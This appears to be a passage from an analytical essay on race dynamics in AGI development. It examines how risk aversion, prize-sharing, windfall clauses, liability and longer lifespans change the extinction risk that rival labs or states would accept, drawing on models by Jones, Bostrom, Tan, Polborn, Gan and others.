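Suppose two parties each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 30% of what it had before. But if the total grows a thousandfold, even a party that gets only 10% has 200 times what it started with. An equal split would give each party 1,000 times its starting resources, and a party that took 90% would have 1,800 times its starting resources.

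Drexler illustrates this with logarithmic utility, which does not quite support his conclusion. Taking 90% instead of half multiplies a party's resources by 1.8, which adds the same 0.59 to utility whether the total has grown by 50% or a thousandfold. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay that makes the same argument, acknowledges this in a footnote but replies that most people would be far more eager to double an income of $100,000 than one of $100 million. That is a reason to think γ is above 1, in which case the gap does shrink as the total grows.

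Even with logarithmic utility, the argument works once we include the cost of conflict, which Drexler also stresses. Suppose each party can either accept a guaranteed equal split or try to take 90%. If the attempt fails, the party keeps only what it has today. The table gives the highest chance of failure at which the attempt is still worthwhile.

| γ | Total grows by 50% | Total grows a thousandfold |
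|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 44% |
| 1 | 59% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 0.04% |

With logarithmic utility, the extra 0.59 is more than the whole gain from an equal split when resources grow by 50%, but less than a tenth of that gain when they grow a thousandfold. An attempt to seize nine-tenths of the world's resources would quite plausibly fail more than 8% of the time. It could also end in a war that leaves everyone much worse off than today, which would lower the acceptable chance of failure further.

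The essay adds that some wants can be fully satisfied, and that one person can use information without leaving less for anyone else. Both make a larger share less valuable. Drexler also thinks that great wealth could end poverty without changing who is richest. In his example, billionaires build starships while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

The argument's main weakness, as the essay emphasises, is that it requires the parties to treat the whole expansion as a single decision. A thousandfold increase is about the same as 17 successive increases of 50%. If the parties fight over each increase separately, the odds in the middle column of the table apply every time, and the temptation to grab never falls. To avoid this, they would need to agree on how to divide the gains before most of the growth happens, and to believe that the growth is coming.

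### The case for agreeing early

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that rivals can more easily agree to share while nobody knows who will win. If extra wealth quickly becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, they should want something like insurance against losing. Suppose two rivals with γ = 2 have equal chances of winning, and the winner's consumption rises a hundredfold while the loser's stays the same. Each would value this gamble about as much as a guaranteed doubling of their consumption. If they agreed to share equally, each would get about a fiftyfold rise.

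They also appeal to fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of extinction, so she should also share the benefits. Sharing could become very cheap. They estimate that once the world economy is 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would pay for a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone. They think it matters most that the share given away is not zero, because even 0.1% from an extremely rich state could transform the lives of everyone else.

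Jones's curve with γ = 2 supports this emphasis on the first small share. On the repaired version, raising a loser's consumption from a tenth of today's level to today's level adds 4.8 to their utility, and unlimited wealth would add only 1 more. But removing the incentive to race would take a larger guarantee. If every loser is guaranteed L times today's consumption, the risk worth taking for unlimited consumption is 1/(7L). A guarantee of $40,000, about what the average American consumes in Jones's calibration, still leaves that risk at 14%. Lowering it to 1% would take a guarantee about 14 times as large.

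### Windfall clauses

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose a way for companies to make such a promise. A company that signs the clause agrees in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

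In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion. If the company has a 1% chance of ever earning that much, they estimate that signing today has an expected cost of about $650 million. That is 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015, so a big company could afford it.

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI, but a windfall clause could also make the race safer. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. The winner's level of safety, between 0 and 1, is the chance that everyone avoids disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity, which measures how bad a rival's safe win is compared with disaster. If a team values its own safe win at 1 and disaster at 0, an enmity of 0.5 means that it values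 a rival's safe win at 0.5. Enmity equals the cutoff in this section's first table, so for a hundredfold prize it would be 0.19 with linear utility, 0.02 with logarithmic utility and 0.0004 with γ = 2.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to this model. When the teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The lead is measured relative to the speed a team would lose by being completely safe. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4.

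Suppose the winner must now donate half of the prize to causes that every team values at 80% as much as keeping the money itself. Winning safely is then worth 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 instead of 1, and losing safely is worth 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65 instead of 0.5. The gap falls from 50% of the value of winning to 28%, so the leader's safety rises to 72%. The leader's expected utility also rises, from 0.40 to 0.65, despite the donation.

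Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous, because they gain more from the extra safety. Bova and colleagues also suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. A leader so far ahead that it would be completely safe anyway has nothing to gain from signing, which is another reason to seek agreement early.

The model assumes that the losers value the donations highly, but they might not. The $488 billion in O'Keefe and colleagues' example would be only about $50 each for ten billion people, too little to matter much to a defeated rival. The clause could matter much more at higher profits, since a company whose profits equalled half of world output would owe about 22% of world output.

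A badly designed clause could even widen the gap. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that letting the winning company's chief executive choose the causes gives that person a vast fund for their political projects. The clause also takes money from shareholders, who may include the defeated rivals. Suppose the winner in the previous example values the donated half of its profits as much as the half it keeps, but the rival thinks those causes are 70% as bad as disaster. Losing is then worth 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, and the gap grows from 0.5 to 0.6. The post suggests that companies agree on the same beneficiaries in advance, which would remove much of this problem.

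### Power and broken promises

Sharing works less well for racers who want something other than consumption. Forethought points out that two sides whose goals are linear in resources will usually gain little from compromise, unless the same resources can serve both goals at once. Racers cannot share rank, and *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* accepts that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic" however rich everyone becomes.

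But people also want power in order to be safe from others, and that kind of power can be shared. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. A settlement that protected everyone's control over their own life would remove much of the fear that drives a defensive race. It would not satisfy a leader who wants supremacy, and it would require weapons and institutions that let weaker parties defend themselves. Drexler believes such defences are technically possible, but his claim is much more speculative than the arithmetic of sharing wealth.

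The most serious problem is that the winner might not keep its promise. In a critique written in 2020 and later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike considers a company that makes $11 trillion in a year. He argues that the company could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. His example assumes a harsher clause than the one O'Keefe and colleagues propose, which never takes more than half of the profits, but the incentive to escape theirs would still be enormous.

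The incentive to break the promise also depends on the curvature of the winner's utility. A winner with γ = 2 who is a hundred times richer than today would lose only 0.01 units of utility by giving half away, compared with 50 units under linear utility. Diversified shareholders are much closer to the linear case than a founder is, so a company might fight the clause even if its founder would happily pay.

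Courts might not be much help in enforcing the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law allows directors to sign it partly because a windfall is so unlikely. But *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* warns that a company could later use a similar argument to avoid paying damages, by claiming that the losses from its breach were too remote. The post suggests stating in the contract that a windfall is not "remote speculation" and making performance of the promise, not damages, the main remedy. Better drafting would help against a company that still obeys the courts, but a winner powerful enough to subjugate its rivals could ignore court orders.

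Bova and colleagues argue that the clause is credible because companies would rarely want to withdraw from it as they learn who is ahead. Their argument is reassuring for the period before anyone wins, when withdrawing would make the race more dangerous for everyone. It does not apply afterwards, because the winner has already benefited from its rivals' caution and can only lose by paying.

Agreements to stop developing AI have an advantage over promises to share the prize, because rivals can respond to each other while the race is still on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that stops can never restart. But if companies observe each other perfectly, they race no further than a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they notice a stop only after a delay and trust is low enough, they race until disaster even when each would prefer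 that both stop. The winner has to keep a promise to share the prize only after the race is over, when the losers may have no way to retaliate. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could eventually make contracts impossible to break, but rivals need to trust each other before anyone has built it.

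## What risk aversion does when the catastrophe is shared

Rivals who cannot trust each other's promises must decide how much safety to give up for speed. Extra effort left a player poorer in the contests over money described earlier, but in an AGI race it also raises the chance that everyone dies. Most models of such races assume risk-neutral players or do not specify where the players' payoffs come from, so we can use Jones's utility curves to work out what risk aversion would change.

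### The price of a better chance of winning

Suppose a racer survives with probability 1 − p and, if they survive, wins with probability q. With the utility of death at zero, their expected utility is

(1 − p) × [q × uW + (1 − q) × uL].

Going slightly faster raises the chance of winning by dq and the risk of extinction by dp. This is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × dq × (uW − uL) > dp × [q × uW + (1 − q) × uL].

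The left side is the increase in the chance of winning times the gap in value between winning and losing, counted only if people survive. The right side is the added risk times the average value of surviving. Technology and the rivals' choices determine dq and dp, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes the relationship between them as a trade-off between safety and performance. The curvature of the utility function changes both the gap and the value of surviving.

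The table shows how many percentage points of extinction risk are worth accepting to raise the chance of winning by one percentage point. The figures are for a case where the rivals are evenly matched, the risk so far is small, and the winner's consumption rises a hundredfold.

| Loser's consumption | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the winner's | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| The same as today | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
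| A fifth of today's | 1.8 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The last figure uses the repaired version of Jones's curve, which falls in a straight line to zero at low consumption. Risk aversion makes racers much more careful if the loser keeps what they have today. But if losing means poverty, a racer with γ = 2 will accept slightly more catastrophe risk for a better chance of winning than one with logarithmic utility.

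Gan's model of three labs gives a sense of how much this could matter. The labs care only about the money they have at stake, and the winner's stake is four times a loser's. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger, measured as the sum of the monthly hazards of catastrophe, before a lab will accept the delay. Under a common rule for all three labs, 0.25 percentage points would make up for receiving the money a month later. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points: 0.25 for the later payoff, 0.5 because it counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, and 7.5 because delay lowers its chance of winning. The race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under the common rule.

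Suppose that the head of each lab values life as in Jones's calibration, and would consume as much as today's average American after losing and four times as much after winning. The 7.5 points then fall to 2.1 with linear utility, 1.1 with logarithmic utility and 0.6 with γ = 2. Most of the fall comes from counting the lab head's own life at all, and the rest comes from the curvature of utility. With γ = 2, a lab would accept a month's delay for a reduction of about 1.4 points. Gan's results for slightly lower and higher requirements imply a catastrophe risk between 12% and 33%.

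This doesn't show that real labs would slow down. Gan set the effect of speed on the chance of winning so that the labs in the model would race at full speed. If real lab heads value their lives this way and still race at full speed, speed must matter far more to winning than it does in the model.

### How curvature fixes the cost of catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues model two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence. If both pause, one of them still wins superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe. If a state that raced wins, the risk is 15%. In their main example, racing while an equally capable rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

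A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. W measures the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. The zero on this scale is therefore total defeat, and not the present. A state should pause when its rival pauses if

C ≥ W × L × (1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1,

and it should pause even when its rival races if

C ≥ s × W × L × (e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and B measures how much racing improves a state's odds (1.5 in the main example). For two equally capable states with W = 1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If C is below 1.6, each state should race whatever the other does. Between the thresholds, each should do what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, both should pause regardless.

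Roussel and colleagues leave the value of C open, but the utility curves largely determine it. Both conditions depend only on (C + 1)/W, which is the difference between winning and catastrophe divided by the difference between winning and losing. We can therefore put the loser's position at zero by setting W to 1, and C becomes

C = (uL − uD) / (uW − uL).

If the loser keeps today's consumption, C is the loss from extinction divided by the gain from success. For a million-fold rise in consumption, C is 6/999,999 (about 0.000006) with linear utility, 6/13.8 (about 0.4) with logarithmic utility, and 6/1 = 6 with γ = 2. The next table also gives C for other kinds of defeat.

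| Loser's consumption | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the winner's | 4 | 88 | 28 million |
| The same as today | 0.000006 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Half of today's | 0.000006 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| A fifth of today's | 0.000005 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

When the loser keeps today's consumption, states with linear or logarithmic utility race, while states with γ = 2 are in a trust game and can agree to pause. But what the loser gets matters about as much as risk aversion. Even risk-neutral states can agree to pause if the loser gets 80% of the winner's consumption, and even states with γ = 2 race if losing cuts their consumption by 80% from today's level.

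When one state has a lead, both can have reason to pause without trusting each other. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. It should pause whatever its rival does if C is above about 1.4, and the weaker state should pause in response if C is above about 3.6. Both therefore pause when C is 6, but when C is 2.5 the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

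If a pause meant having no superintelligence at all, agreement would be harder. With γ = 2, a state that broke such an agreement and was sure to win would run a 15% risk of catastrophe for unlimited consumption. It would accept at most 14%, so the agreement would barely hold, and with logarithmic utility it would collapse.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the loss of control as damaging, and they point to expert letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. We can learn little about C from this evidence. People may be more worried because they think a catastrophe is more likely, which the model represents separately. Two governments could also agree on how likely extinction is and how terrible it would be, and still have very different values of C because one has much more use for the prize.

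### When the size of the disaster cancels out

The thresholds above imply that a terrible enough catastrophe makes states pause. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two risk-neutral players can deploy AGI worth V at a cost of I. With probability s it is safe and the first to deploy takes everything. Otherwise both suffer a loss of D. Deploying first is worth

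s × V − (1 − s) × D − I,

and letting the rival deploy first is worth

−(1 − s) × D.

Both expressions include the expected loss, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/s, regardless of D.

Suppose AGI has an 85% chance of being safe, costs 10 to deploy and would cause a loss of 100 if it failed. Each player wants to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 11.8, but expects to gain from deploying it only if it is worth more than 29.4. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region. If the loss were 1,000, the upper value would rise to 188 and the lower one would not change. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive.

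Concave utility changes none of this when the catastrophe is extinction. A player survives with probability s whoever deploys, so winning is worth s × uW and losing is worth s × uL, plus the same term for death in each case. Concavity affects how much a player wants to win, but the player should still deploy first as long as winning is better than losing and the cost of deployment is small.

For disasters that people survive, curvature breaks the exact cancellation, because the player who deployed has also paid for the attempt and has less left to live on. Suppose a player has γ = 2, and an attempt costs a fifth of today's consumption and fails half the time. Success would give the winner unlimited consumption and leave the loser at today's level, so winning is worth 0.5 units of utility in expectation. If failure left everyone with 90% of today's consumption before that cost, paying for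 the attempt would lower expected utility by only 0.16, and the player should deploy. If failure left everyone with half of today's consumption before the cost, paying for the attempt would lower expected utility by 0.67, and the player should not deploy. With linear utility, the cost would lower expected utility by the same amount in both cases.

A more serious objection is that Tan compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy first. When AGI is worth 20 and the loss is 100, deploying first is worth −8 and letting the rival do so is worth −15. But if neither player deploys, both get zero. A player who expects the rival to wait should also wait, which makes this another trust game. The size of the disaster cancels out only if someone is sure to deploy. Tan replies in effect that the race has already begun and that players should take their rival's acceleration as given. That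 may be true of the current race, but then the result is more a product of distrust than an unavoidable consequence of shared risk.

The cancellation also fails if a player's own haste adds to the danger, and a worse catastrophe then reduces the risk that player should accept. Suppose the rival's AGI has an 85% chance of being safe, and a player can beat the rival only by lowering that chance. If γ = 2, the winner gets unlimited consumption and the loser keeps today's consumption, the player should accept up to 12 percentage points of extra risk. If extinction is twice as bad as the loss to the people who die in it, the limit falls to about 6.5 points.

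The effect runs the other way if players think they are safer than their rivals. In Tan's example, the "saviour's trap", a larger disaster is a stronger reason to deploy first. With a cost of 10 and a loss of 100, a player who thinks their own system has an 85% chance of being safe and the rival's has an 80% chance should deploy once AGI is worth 5.9, rather than 11.8. If the two probabilities are swapped, they should wait until it is worth 18.8.

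For the same reason, Tan seems too pessimistic about warning shots, smaller disasters that reveal the danger of AI. He argues that they will not slow the race unless they change the payoffs, because players would only raise their estimate of D. But a warning shot could also convince players that their own haste is dangerous, or that their rivals are now frightened enough to stop. A warning shot would speed up the race, however, if each player concluded that only the others were careless.

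Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can pause, watch each other and start again. Safety advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety. When this hazard is low, both firms always race in equilibrium. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The size of the danger matters here because a leader that pauses reduces it, and a rival that catches up has the same reason to pause.

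These firms are risk-neutral about profits. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and safety advances half as fast as AI does at full speed. If both firms slow down to the pace of safety, profits grow by 5% a year, and the firms are jointly better off than if they race when racing carries an effective hazard of more than 5% a year. Owners whose utility levels off as profits rise would give up that growth for a smaller reduction in danger. But cooperation becomes harder if firms can hide new systems before releasing them, because a firm that breaks the agreement can gain a larger lead before its rival responds.

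### Liability and prize-sharing

The first of Tan's two proposed remedies is to make a company liable for deploying an unsafe AGI. Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, so the company would have to post collateral in advance and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the model, a liability of 2D makes the leader deploy only when the two players together would gain on balance, because each of them stands to lose D. A liability of D is enough to close the suicide region as he first defines it. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral equal to the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller sums would still help.

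The threat of losing money does little to deter a winner whose utility has levelled off. If γ = 2 and their consumption has risen a hundredfold, losing an amount equal to their consumption before winning lowers their utility by only 0.0001 units, while winning raised it by almost one unit. The collateral would deter them more if they had to give up consumption to post it before the race ended.

The second remedy is to share the prize. The smallest share for the loser that would prevent premature deployment is

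(1 − s) × D / (I + 2 × (1 − s) × D).

With the numbers above, the loser must get 37.5% of the prize if the loss is 100 and 48% if it is 1,000. The required split approaches an equal one as the catastrophe gets worse, because risk-neutral players still want to win if the shares differ much.

Risk-averse players need much less sharing. Suppose AGI produces a thousand times today's average consumption, and the winner gives a tenth of it to a loser who would otherwise stay at today's level. The gap between the winner's utility and the loser's falls from 999 to 800 with linear utility, from 6.9 to 2.2 with logarithmic utility, and from 1 to 0.009 with γ = 2. Prize-sharing is therefore a much more promising remedy than fines for players whose utility has a ceiling, provided the loser can count on being paid.

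### Racers who get richer as they race

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) lets AI make people richer during the race, whereas in the models so far the prize arrives at the end. The paper is a draft student thesis with a few unfinished passages, but it is useful because it combines Jones's utility function with the race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. As in Jones's year-by-year model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% risk of extinction. Two teams choose how much AI to use. The follower starts behind, so it must use AI for Δ more years than the leader to win. The loser gets a fraction 1 − b of the winner's consumption.

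The leader wants to use the amount of AI that is best for society. If that isn't enough to make the follower give up, the leader uses more, until the follower is indifferent between overtaking and losing. With logarithmic utility, overtaking would gain the follower −log(1 − b) units of utility, and would cost it a fraction 1 − e^(−δΔ) of its chance of survival, where δ is the yearly risk. The follower gives up when

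v(c) = −log(1 − b) / (1 − e^(−δΔ)).

A planner would instead stop at v(c) = g/δ, which is 10 in this example.

In Currie's main example, the loser gets 70% of the winner's consumption and the lead is 1.8 years. The race then continues until v(c) is about 20. AI is used for about 140 years, compared with 40 under the planner. Consumption rises more than a million-fold instead of 55-fold, and the chance of survival is 25% instead of 67%. The draft misprints these chances as 0.25% and 0.67%, but the underlying calculations are right. Expected utility is 4.9, less than the 6 that everyone would have without AI.

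However, the model assumes that the follower's extra years of AI use add risk but not consumption, although AI use raises consumption everywhere else. If they did add consumption, overtaking would be more attractive, and the leader would have to use AI for much longer to prevent it. AI use would reach 239 years, and the chance of survival would be 9%. The lead needed to make the race as safe as the planner's choice would rise from 3.6 years to about 29.

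Currie gives results mainly for logarithmic utility. The table extends the example to more sharply curved utility.

| γ | Risk the planner accepts | Risk in the race | Risk in the race if the follower's extra AI use adds consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 75% | 91% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 15% |
| 3 | 2% | 7% | 8% |

Competition roughly doubles or triples the risk under each curve, but the choice of curve changes it more. Two rivals with γ = 2 run less risk while racing than a logarithmic planner would choose with no rival.

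The racers eventually stop because AI makes both of them richer, so the follower has more to lose and, if γ is above 1, less to gain from winning. Faster growth ends the race sooner. If AI raised consumption by 20% a year, the race would end after 70 years of AI use instead of 140, with a 50% chance of survival. The planner would also want to use AI for 70 years in that case. A poorer follower holds out longer. If it started with half the leader's consumption, the leader would have to use AI for about seven more years before the follower gave up.

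All this assumes that the loser gets richer along with the winner. Currie bases the loser's share on Japan, whose GDP per person was about 77% of America's in 1980. One defeated country that became an ally of the winner is weak evidence about how the winner of an AGI race would behave. If the loser instead stayed at today's consumption, the follower in the example would never give up once the winner was about 12% richer than today. This holds for both γ = 2 and logarithmic utility, because the gap would keep growing while the extra risk of overtaking stayed below 2%.

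In a second model, Currie lets the teams spend money on safety as well as on capabilities. The leader can then discourage the follower by making its own AGI safer, because the follower then has less to fear from losing. The leader may even spend more on safety than a planner would.

### Why the boldest racer sets the risk

Rivals may also differ in how risk-averse they are. In a contest over money, the more cautious player usually spends less and accepts a lower chance of winning. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that when the danger is shared, cautious players end up taking as much risk as bold ones.

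Each player in this model chooses how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning. But if any player loosens its restraints past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the risk depends only on the loosest restraints. A player who is more careful than the most reckless rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restraints to match that rival's. The shared level of risk then depends on whether the player who most wants to win would gain by loosening its restraints further.

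Polborn sets the payoff from a catastrophe at −1 and from losing safely at 0, and gives each player its own value for winning. The model has no utility curve, so the value of winning must reflect all differences in attitudes to risk. In Jones's terms, this value is (uW − uL)/(uL − uD), the inverse of C when the loser's position is zero. If the loser keeps today's consumption, the value cannot exceed one-sixth with γ = 2, but for a million-fold prize it is 2.3 with logarithmic utility and about 167,000 with linear utility.

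In one example, the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restraints are, and a player whose technology is 10% stronger than its only rival's wins 57% of the time. For the million-fold prize, two rivals with γ = 2 can settle at a risk of 10%. Two rivals with logarithmic utility can settle at no lower than 45%, and two risk-neutral rivals at no lower than 60%. If a player with γ = 2 faces one with logarithmic utility, the risk is also at least 45%, so one less cautious player can undo the caution of everyone else.

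The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, faced this kind of choice in 1942, when his colleagues feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn quotes his first reaction, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Someone with that view puts no value on winning, but in this model anyone who values winning even slightly would match a more reckless rival, because holding back would no longer protect humanity.

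Risk aversion helps less when a small advantage is decisive. If a player whose technology is 10% stronger wins 95% of the time instead of 57%, even two rivals with γ = 2 run a catastrophe risk of at least 54%. If everyone else has abandoned all restraint, a player's best response is always to do the same. Cautious players might stay more careful if loosening restraints cost money, since they would have less reason to pay for it.

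Polborn also finds that the race is most dangerous with two rivals, and that adding rivals makes it safer as long as nobody values winning more than they fear catastrophe. With many rivals, a small step forward is unlikely to win the race, but whoever takes it still bears the whole added risk to their own life. The condition on the value of winning always holds with γ = 2 if the loser keeps today's consumption. It holds with logarithmic utility for prizes up to about 400 times today's consumption, and with linear utility for prizes up to seven times.

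The benefit of extra rivals is smaller than Polborn's formula implies, because the formula considers only small changes in a player's restraints. Suppose a 10% advantage is nearly decisive between two players, and winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. The formula gives a risk of 42% with two players and 21% with ten. But at 21%, one of the ten could loosen its restraints by a tenth, raise its chance of winning from 10% to 66%, and be better off. The lowest risk at which no player would do this is about 34%.

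In other models, more rivals make the race more dangerous. In Gan's main case, adding a third lab raises the share of computing power spent on capability research from 11% to 50%, and a fourth raises it to the maximum of 95%. As labs are added, each accounts for a smaller share of the total hazard, so it has less reason to slow down. The effect of an extra rival therefore depends on whether the danger comes from the most reckless lab or from all the labs together.

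### Racing for a prize not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting the industry's resources among more firms increases the danger. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, Dziuda explains why firms in their model may race even when success has a negative expected value. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

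A ceiling on utility doesn't prevent this. Suppose two rivals with γ = 2 start with a utility of 6, and winning a race would raise the winner's utility to 7 while the loser stayed at 6. The risk of extinction is 15% if one of them races and 20% if both do. If one is going to race, the other's expected utility is 0.85 × 6 = 5.1 if it stays out and 0.8 × 6.5 = 5.2 if it joins with an even chance of winning. Both therefore race, although both would be better off without AGI. With logarithmic utility and a million-fold prize, the same race would give each of them an expected utility of 10.3, well above the 6 they started with. Risk-averse rivals are therefore more likely to end up in a race that they would all have preferred to avoid.

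One way out might be for a single firm to slow down. According to UChicago Harris, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, their response depends on how many rivals there are and how much more the winner gets than the losers. If there are only two labs and one slows down a little, the other always slows down too. If there are three, the other two slow down only if the winner's extra gain is more than three times what a loser keeps. For lab heads with γ = 2 who would keep today's consumption after losing, that gain is at most a sixth of what they would keep, so they would speed up slightly. They would do so because, with one competitor falling behind, each of the other two has closer to an even chance of winning, which makes a little more speed worth more to them.

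## Why longer life raises the acceptable risk

In all these races, players with γ = 2 gain little from more consumption. But AGI could also lengthen their lives by leading to cures for cancer, heart disease and perhaps ageing. A ceiling on how good each year can be does not limit the value of having more years. Someone who would refuse a 15% risk of death for unlimited wealth might therefore accept a much higher risk for a much longer life.

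### If AI halved the death rate

Jones adds longer life to his model of a single gamble. Without AI, 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. Success halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. If AI also raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the cutoff is 29% at γ = 2 and 26.5% at γ = 3. To separate the two benefits, the table also includes cutoffs calculated with Jones's formula for an AI that halves the death rate but leaves growth at 2%.

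| γ | Cutoff for faster growth alone | For half the death rate alone | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 and γ = 3, almost all of the acceptable risk comes from longer life. Halving the death rate lowers the planner's yearly discount from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the value of constant utility from 50 times its yearly value (1/0.02) to about 67 times (1/0.015). The planner should therefore accept a risk of up to 25% (1 − 50/67), even if consumption never grows.

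Neither γ nor the value of a year of life appears in this calculation. A person risks losing all their future years to gain more years of the same kind, so the value of a year multiplies both the loss and the gain. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units". So rich and poor people should accept the same risk for a longer life, but different risks for growth.

The point is even clearer in Jones's year-by-year model. A person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction and m is the ordinary death rate. Only the sum matters to that person, so an AI that lowers m by half a percentage point makes up for a yearly extinction risk of the same size.

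### Patience and the birth rate

When the prize is only consumption and γ is above 1, a more patient planner accepts less risk. Longer life can reverse this. Jones considers a planner whose yearly discount, before ordinary deaths, is −0.45% instead of 1%. The discount can be negative because Jones subtracts the birth rate from the planner's impatience to account for people born later. Adding the death rate, which AI lowers, brings the discount to 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. A constant level of utility is then worth 182 times its yearly value without AI and 2,000 times with it.

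If AI also brings infinite consumption, the more patient planner's cutoff at γ = 2 is 91%, compared with 30% for the less patient one. If AI did not affect the death rate, greater patience would instead lower the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%.

A person would still live 200 years on average with AI, so the 2,000 years are not one person's life. One way to get Jones's numbers is to assume that the planner has no impatience and that yearly births equal 0.45% of the population. The population then shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI and by 0.05% with it. Total years of life are 11 times higher with AI, and 90% of the years with AI would be lived by people not yet born.

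Jones argues that the assumption of a fixed birth rate is not important, although it may seem to drive the result because longer lives then permanently raise population growth. He gives an example in which the number of births each year is fixed instead. Doubling lifespans then eventually doubles the population, and a planner with no discounting would accept a risk of up to 50%, which is still huge but much less than 91%. A lower discount rate still raises the cutoff. If the death rate halves as before and consumption stays constant, the cutoff is 25% with a discount rate of 1% and 45% with a rate of 0.1%, and it never exceeds 50%.

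People who live longer might instead have fewer children, so that the population stays the same size. A planner who adds up everyone's utility then sees no gain from longer lives, and only the small cutoffs for consumption remain. Most people would not value their lives this way, because they would much rather live to 200 than die at 100 and be replaced by a stranger.

### What a 97% cutoff means

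In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoids the question of births by counting only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If AGI goes well, he assumes that medicine can keep everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching AGI therefore raises life expectancy if

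(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

or p < 97%. More generally, the cutoff is 1 − m1/m0, where m0 and m1 are the yearly mortality hazards before and after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400.

If life after AGI were also twice as good, the cutoff would be 98.6%. Under this calculation, much smaller gains can also justify large risks. If AGI added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33%, or 67% if life were also twice as good.

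These figures are based on average years of life. A 97% risk of extinction leaves a 3% chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42 years, slightly more than 40. But a person's chance of being alive in ten years would fall from 78% to 3%. Hardly anyone would accept this unless they cared only about the average number of years.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom says the model is meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He chose 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to answer critics who had claimed or implied that AI would shorten life expectancy even at much lower risks. Readers had some reason to misunderstand, since the paper's own table heading calls these figures "acceptable AI-risk". But the paper also warns that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

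### How the option to wait changes the answer

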